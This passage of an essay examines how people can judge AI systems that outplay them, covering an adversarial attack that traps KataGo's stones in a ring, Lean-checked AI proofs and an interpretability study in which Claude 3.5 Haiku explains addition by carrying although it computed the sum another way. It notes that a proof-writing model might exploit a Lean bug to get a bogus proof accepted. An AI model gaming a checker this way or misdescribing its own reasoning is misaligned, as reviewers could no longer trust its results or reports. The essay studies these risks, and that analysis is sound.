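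Shin Jin-seo's second game against KataGo contains both kinds of play. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how he played a sequence of more than 50 moves without an error. Programs introduced this type of sequence, and he could have played it from memory. Later he secured his advantage by cutting a large group of White's stones in two, although KataGo's calculations gave fighting a lower chance of success. If he had adopted the program's evaluations as his standard, he would have had no reason to make the cut.

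### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, and to teach them to experts. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z, and a search explores how play might continue. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

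v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a weaker one. In other words, the weighted sum of the numbers had to be at least as high along the preferred line. For ideas that involve avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Among the weights that worked, they chose those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave only a few of the numbers in play. Each v is a candidate for a concept, such as gaining space, but it comes without a name or an explanation.

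To find out which candidates were useful, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each one, and checked whether it then chose the full program's move in new positions. They discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates at this stage, then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because these were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. At these rates, about 17 or 18 in every thousand candidates pass both steps.

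Four grandmasters, all with ratings above 2600, took part in the human study. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
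|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Without the first grandmaster, the total rises only from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect surprising answers. The results are encouraging, but they can't show how much these players learned or whether they would win more games.

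An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The players' comments are better evidence of whether they saw merit in its moves. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first attacked with it from g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained that the pawn on h6 would give White's own pawns something to attack. Other chess players can assess that reason without trusting AlphaZero.

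In another position, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed on c5. The researchers marked the grandmaster wrong. Given AlphaZero's strength, he probably was, but the study had no independent way to check. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. This lowered their scores, although a player who considers a recommendation and rejects it may be using judgement that someone who merely copies moves lacks.

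Even a good explanation of AlphaZero's move may not describe how the program found it. Schut and colleagues tested whether some of the patterns they had identified inside the network affected its choices. When they strengthened the pattern for a known strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence about how the program chooses moves, but it doesn't show that the grandmaster's remarks about the pawn on h6 match the computation that led to the bishop move.

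### The encircling attack

Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that programs far stronger than any professional would lose to a strategy simple enough for an amateur to learn. They trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of these programs. The attacker's best-known method relies on the basic rule of capture, which lets a player remove a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it is too late to save it.

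The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo looked further ahead, making ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the paper's authors learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself. When neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, so those games did little to correct the mistake. Strong human opponents also had little reason to aim for such strange positions. KataGo had earned its superb record in the kinds of position it played well. Its users had licensed it as a competent player on that record, much as Jones's neighbours license her as someone who can add after a few dozen sums.

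KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested these repairs by training new attackers, one of which won 65 per cent of its games against the version of December 2023. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker, which used a larger ring, still won 56 per cent of its games against the version of May 2024 when that version made 65,536 visits per move. The repairs helped, since the original attack had done better against the undefended program, but they taught KataGo to handle particular rings better without removing the weakness. According to the paper, a human could easily handle all the shapes inside the rings correctly.

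People could therefore see that KataGo was wrong here, despite its record. They had always been able to judge such positions, but a program trained to win by any means had to find them first. Nobody had to redefine good play to fit KataGo's moves. Its developers treated the losses as faults and tried to correct them, as one would expect if winning was still the standard. But players could understand this fault because it ended in the capture of a large group. If KataGo regularly lost half a point in some subtle openings, humans probably wouldn't notice, and only a stronger program could expose the fault.

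### Questions without a scoreboard

As Dean notes, Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. Players agree in advance on what counts as winning, and programs can easily repeat a game thousands of times. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because right answers are much easier to establish in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

Most questions people ask AI systems have no such check. Someone who asks whether to have an operation can't live through the next ten years both with it and without it. A trial on many patients can show which choice is usually better, but it may not include anyone with her combination of illnesses. And if someone asks whether a clause in a contract is fair, or why an empire fell, no later event counts as winning or losing. If every doctor in a hospital had trained with the same diagnostic program, and it had a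 blind spot like KataGo's, the doctors would probably agree with its mistakes, and no opponent would be trying to beat it.

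## Mathematical proofs too long or too hard for referees

A theorem has no final score either, but mathematicians can check a proof one step at a time. Normally one or two referees read it for a journal, and other mathematicians read it later if they need the result. Even when experts can follow the whole argument, they sometimes all miss the same mistake. In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error in it. Since the 1970s mathematicians have also had to decide what to do with proofs that no referee could finish reading.

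### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border always differ. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that replacing any arrangement on the list with a smaller one gives a smaller map, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map has a four-colouring, since the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction. Checking all the replacements took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody has read through those calculations.

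In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over all of it and verify it. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein similarly reserves the word "proof" for something people can easily reproduce. Nobody can survey Appel and Haken's calculations. Mathematicians believe the result because a computer program's output indicated success. Tymoczko regards that output as experimental evidence, so on his view, calling the result a theorem lets such evidence into mathematics.

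Tymoczko compares this with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius named Simon publishes many important proofs that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to read, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thinks an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting the computer. The Martians have given Simon the kind of licence that Jones's neighbours gave her, and they rely on it where they could not catch a mistake.

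Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. On his view, mathematicians had found a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. He is probably right about the concept, since few mathematicians would say that a valid argument stops being a proof when it gets too long for human readers. But Tymoczko was right that assertability conditions had changed, because mathematicians had begun to assert a theorem based on a program that might contain mistakes.

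### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with long computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, spent four years on the proof and then said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof completely. The journal still published it in 2005.

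The referees' figure is hard to interpret. They had found no serious error in what they checked, but a single bad step can invalidate a proof, and it could have been in the part they hadn't checked. Hales decided that a machine would have to check everything. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a program could verify, which took until August 2014.

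Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. He lists the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem among the results that now have one. Georges Gonthier completed the formal proof of the latter in 2005. The program that checks his proof also checks the computer calculations that worried Tymoczko, so mathematicians no longer have to trust Appel and Haken's original code.

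### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In other cases, experts have read a proof and still disagree about it. The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. In 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, which is smaller than 32. Normally the product is larger than c. The conjecture implies that c rarely exceeds the product by much. More precisely, for any ε > 0, only finitely many such sums have c greater than the product raised to the power 1 + ε.

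Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, in four papers totalling more than 500 pages and based on a theory he had developed largely alone. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper has a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory by treating some objects as identical when the theory has to keep them distinct. A journal where he was chief editor published the papers in 2021, after he had stepped aside from the decision. Some mathematicians close to him accept the proof, and many others do not.

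The community-agreement criterion doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides also disagree about who is competent. Mochizuki's defenders say that the critics have not understood the theory. If someone must accept Corollary 3.12 to count as understanding it, the criterion is circular. If a strong record elsewhere in number theory is enough to count as competent, many competent people reject the proof.

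A formal proof could settle the matter without anyone first deciding who is competent to judge it, since the abc conjecture takes only a line or two to state. A June 2026 presentation by Lean (2026), the organisation behind the most popular software for this purpose, listed Mochizuki's theory among its projects and marked three others as completed, but not this one. An unfinished formalisation is weak evidence either way, because translating a correct proof can also take years.

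In 2020 Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about it. According to the same presentation, a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections and also simplified it, all without fully understanding it.

### How a proof assistant checks a step

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Xataka explains that it has two main parts. The larger one, the elaborator, translates what people write, including their shortcuts, into a very simple language. The much smaller kernel checks the translation step by step against fixed rules. If a fault in the elaborator produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject it.

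A proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n shows how this works. Lean defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

The first rule covers adding zero on the right, so adding it on the left needs a proof:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The top line is the statement. The next line proves it for 0. The command `rfl` has Lean check that both sides are the same once the definitions are applied, and they are, because 0 + 0 is 0 by the first rule. The last line proves it for n + 1, assuming it holds for n. By the second rule, 0 + (n + 1) is (0 + n) + 1. The assumption gives 0 + n = n, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds 1 to both sides, so (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. Lean allows the proof to use its own result for n because n is smaller than n + 1, so repeating this step always leads down to 0.

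If the author had written `rfl` on the last line as well, Lean would have rejected the proof. After applying the second rule, it would have to compare 0 + n with n, and neither rule turns 0 + n into n when n is unknown.

Anyone can check this proof in a minute, though it also covers numbers with more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits. This doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, who could still ask what people mean by "every natural number" or by the rules themselves. But mathematicians don't have to answer him to find out whether a proof follows the rules.

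Longer proofs consist of the same kind of step, and people can read any single step but not all of them. At ten seconds a line for eight hours a day, someone would need about 16 years to get through 17 million lines. Reading a sample would be almost useless, because if one line were wrong, someone who checked a thousand at random would have a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding it. People can judge each step, but they need the kernel because they don't have time to check them all.

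### What people still have to agree on

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains how to interpret such checks. He asks whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles (runs through Lean without errors), whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean itself.

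The last question matters more when an AI system writes the proof, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit a fault in the proof checker. Lean has had such faults. The security company Trail of Bits found one, since repaired, that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses the fault to make a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked.

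Programmers have therefore written several versions of the kernel in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This precaution is similar to checking digits of π with independent calculations. The kernels should share fewer mistakes than language models do when they judge each other, but they all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could cause errors in all of them.

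Buzzard's questions soon applied to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary proof. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that they had full confidence in the proof.

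Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Volunteers isolated Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independent kernels accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. This addresses the worry about Lean's logic.

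Experts had vetted the statement long before Alpöge used it, and it is short enough for anyone with some training to examine. The zeta function takes a complex number s and gives another complex number. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis says that if the function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. A mathematician might wonder why it excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. In Lean, a function of this kind has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value at 1. If that value were 0 and the statement did not exclude 1, the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

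A bad formal statement can also be too easy to prove. Someone who accidentally wrote a theorem about even prime numbers greater than 2 could prove anything about them, since there are none. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and only a person who knows what the theorem was supposed to say could object.

### Which of the new proofs have passed

Far fewer of the proofs OpenAI released that autumn have had the same scrutiny. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts include purported solutions to several famous questions.

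According to Xena, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts, or around 325, came with some Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a formalisation at about 42 per cent. Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, which left 719, and revised fourteen others. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, which is some evidence that formalisation helps, but three papers with one error between them can't show how reliable the rest are. When Buzzard wrote about the release in November, nobody had systematically run his tests on the Lean code, so even the formalised 45 per cent can't be counted as certified. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

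OpenAI made its best-known claim a month earlier, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a written paper and a Lean version. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof establishes two of the official formulations, and that the flow involves a smooth external force. Hales counts this "forced blowup" among the formalised theorems.

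On the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no external force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team had checked the proof two days later, and it depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. OpenAI has also claimed that its model proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists tries to decide whether it is correct. For now, outsiders have only the company's word that it is, much as the Martians had only Simon's word.

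The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of these problems, moves more slowly. On 22 November it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute still uses community agreement to decide who gets the money, but it would be strange to say that the theorem becomes true only when the institute accepts the proof, in 2028 or later.

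A competing proof written without AI gives some idea of how much difference the formal proof made. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that they were still working through it after Alpöge's vastly longer proof had passed.

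### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Passing Lean's check certifies the Lean proof. It doesn't certify a paper that accompanies it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a small example. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The bad proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. Neither claim is right, as x = 0 shows, since p(0) is 1 but the product is −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The statement was true and Lean accepted a proof of it, but the argument they had asked it to translate was still wrong.

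Bastounis and colleagues argue that the usual procedure encourages this. The model keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the required statement, and no step tests whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from that argument.

They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One step of the paper bounds a function N⁻¹F, which is made from another function F. In Equation 8.19, bounds on F's derivatives up to order m + 4 are enough to bound N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires bounds up to order m + 5. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses an infinite sum whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power of a frequency, while the paper's sum converges with the inverse third power. The Lean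 code also has a different bound and a substantially different argument in a step that bounds a term involving pressure.

These are documented misformalisations, but they seem unlikely to threaten the theorem. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker estimate, so the result doesn't depend on the stronger one in the paper. Hansen himself thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and he doesn't claim in his paper that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the certified proof is almost unreadable, and nobody has certified the more readable one. A mathematician who used equation 8.19 in her own work would have to check it herself.

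Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop and which no program can solve in every case. This means no method works on every text. It is less of an obstacle in practice, since they managed to compare particular steps of this paper with help from the same kind of AI system they were criticising, and then checked carefully themselves.

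Mass formalisation could make the problem worse. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. One source of damage could be unexamined definitions. Alpöge's theorem uses definitions from Mathlib that specialists have examined for years. If later theorems used thousands of machine-written definitions that nobody had examined, people could not easily tell what those theorems meant.

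### Certified before anyone understands it

A referee who follows a traditional proof usually learns something about why the theorem is true. Lean can certify a proof without giving anybody this understanding. Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports other mathematicians' reactions. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof, about as certain as the Kepler referees had been after four years, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing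 that a proof and the understanding of it are now "clearly two quite different things".

Mathematicians reacted similarly to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, found that they weren't learning much from it. Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic counted 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code in the result. Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already had a proof from the 1990s, so there was less to learn in this case.

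The certificate still gives an excellent answer to anyone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But on a practice-based account, mastering a rule usually takes more than reaching a correct result. People who have mastered a rule can explain it, correct others and apply it to new cases, and nobody can yet do that with the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. Scholze's experience suggests this may change, since he called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of his own argument.

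The certificate also doesn't show how the system found the result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours on the Lean version, so the Lean proof can't be a record of the discovery. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it did not release the prompts. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advises treating such claims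 as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

Credit for a proof also depends on how it was produced. In August 2026 OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the problems in an earlier paper for at least a decade. But experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. A kernel would accept a proof whether its ideas were borrowed or original, and it should, because the source of an idea doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. Human mathematicians rarely publish their false starts either, and nobody thinks their proofs are less valid for it.

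### How far this answers the problem

Formal proof is the strongest reply to the claim that public criteria fail once a system outperforms its judges. Nobody can read Alpöge's proof from beginning to end, and no panel of referees has agreed with it in the usual sense. Yet people have very good grounds for thinking that both its reasoning and its conclusion are correct. A win at Go can't provide such grounds for the reasoning behind a move, because the win is compatible with any reason for making it.

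The reply works because the rules for a single step are public and simple. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step and can explain a disputed one to a student. This is much closer to the agreement in judgements that Wittgenstein described than to a vote on the Riemann hypothesis. The judges still rely on a machine, but not the one they are judging, and people who distrust its kernel can write another. Tymoczko's Martians had no comparable way to check what Simon said.

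This vindicates the assertability version of the community-agreement criterion, since everything rests on agreement about the rules. But once people have agreed on the rules, they can't make an invalid proof valid by agreeing to accept it. If most mathematicians had disliked Alpöge's proof, the kernels would have given the same result.

Most subjects have no comparable rules. Hindustan Times points out that software can't certify an unexplained answer in medicine or materials science. Formal languages alone wouldn't solve this. A valid step in a mathematical proof stays valid whatever else anyone learns, but a doctor who infers from a scan that a patient probably has a tumour may have to withdraw the conclusion when she sees an older scan with the same shadow, even if she reasoned well. Whether her step was good depends on everything else she could have known, so nobody can check it from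 that line and the ones before it alone.

Small chances of error also add up over a long argument made of such steps, as they did in Jones's thousand-column sums. In law, people also disagree about how to apply words such as "reasonable" to a new case, and historians have no agreed list of permitted inferences. Parts of these arguments can still be checked exactly. For example, programmers can prove that software meets its specification, though someone has to judge whether the specification itself is right.

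## A language model that adds one way and says it adds another

A proof checker can establish that a written argument is valid, but it doesn't test the process that produced the argument. To learn about that process, we have to study the computation inside the system. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for a sum that any schoolchild can check. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They found that the model had actually computed the sum differently.

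### How to make an attribution graph

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Some layers move information from one word to another. The layers between them transform the information at each word, using many simple units called neurons. Looking at a single neuron explains little, because it usually takes part in many unrelated jobs.

The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neuron layers using different units, called features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but its training penalised it for using many at once, so only about 235 are active at a typical word. This makes it possible to tell what many of the features represent. If a feature is active only in passages about Texas, for example, a researcher can label it "Texas".

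For a particular question, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's, they add a correction term, so that the two agree exactly on that question. They delete the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, group similar features by hand, and draw what remains as a diagram. This is the attribution graph.

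The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in the original and see what happens. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard this as a proper test because the result comes from the original model. A wrong explanation would tend to predict changes that didn't happen.

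### An estimate and a last digit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model worked on the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for sums near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and then to one for sums ending in 5. A third path estimated the size a little more precisely. The model combined the results near the end of the computation. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate that puts the sum between 88 and 97 leaves only 95.

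The researchers tested this by reversing the activity of selected features. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if the estimate survived and the last digit came from 9 + 9 instead. But when they reversed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the 98.

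There is a mathematical reason for the memorised table. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs is high enough, which we can treat as being above zero. Suppose a single feature responded directly to any two numbers that sum to 5, and let f(a, b) be its total when the numbers are a and b. Each number makes its own separate contribution to the total, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

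The feature has to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must therefore be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. No feature can avoid this in one step, so the model needs an intermediate stage, which the table entries for particular pairs of digits provide.

The model also uses the same entries outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the entry for 6 and 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore has something more general than a list of sums it has seen.

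### The method the model described

Any judge would accept the answer, 95, and the model's working. The working partly matches the computation, since the model did look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But the graph contains no carried 1. The tens digit came from the estimates of size, which stayed mostly intact when the researchers disabled the path for the last digit. If the model had carried, disabling that path should have disturbed the tens too. The researchers also made a graph for the version of the question that prompted the description, and found the same features.

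The model is therefore like the pupil who reads 136 off a calculator and fills in flawless steps afterwards, although nothing suggests an attempt to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which come from people who add by carrying. Its method of doing sums came from small adjustments to its connections that made its predictions more accurate, and nothing in training required the explanations to match that method.

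People who ask "How did you get that?" may often want a justification rather than a history. A teacher may be content with any sound working, and on many practice-based accounts, someone who gives a reason mainly undertakes to defend it. Claude's reply would then be a good one, but it also describes what the model did, and people will draw conclusions from that. Column addition works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the reply would expect the model to manage long sums. These paths could not manage such sums by themselves, because a rough size and a last digit are enough for two-digit numbers but do not supply the middle digits of a five-digit sum.

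The model's mistakes might not reveal the difference either. Suppose its estimate came out a little low, at 87. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is also what a child writes if she forgets to carry, so the teacher would see a familiar slip. The mistake would meet Kripke's condition that a speaker's mistakes should look like slips in the usual procedure, even though the model had followed a different one.

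The evidence that the model's description is unfaithful is strong but not conclusive. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they try, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They could have missed a carrying mechanism that works alongside the ones they found. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too, as Šekrst and Geld note. For example, an adult who sees at a glance that 36 + 59 is 95 might say she carried the 1.

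### Adding with dials

Other models seem to add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they use a "Clock" algorithm. Picture a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9. Starting at 6 and moving 9 marks on leads to 5, the last digit of 15. A model can store a position on the dial as the cosine and sine of an angle, and combine two positions with a formula from school trigonometry:

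cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For the last digits of a and b, the angles are x = 2πa/10 and y = 2πb/10. Dials with 2, 5 and 100 marks give more information about the sum. The models also represent a number's size, so the positions of increasing numbers trace a helix rather than a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark altered these representations and found strong evidence that the models use them to add and subtract.

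Ameisen and colleagues think their features amount to more and less precise versions of this method. But some features, such as one for answers that begin with 95, do not correspond to a position on any dial. Ameisen and colleagues also report that their findings broadly agree with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that together favour the right answer. It isn't clear how far these studies found different methods and how far they described similar ones differently. None of these studies found the column method that children learn at school.

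### Sums longer than those in training

Someone who has mastered column addition can add longer numbers than she has ever added before. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested whether language models can. They trained six small and medium-sized models on sums with numbers up to a certain length, then gave them slightly longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. These are some of the results:

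| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

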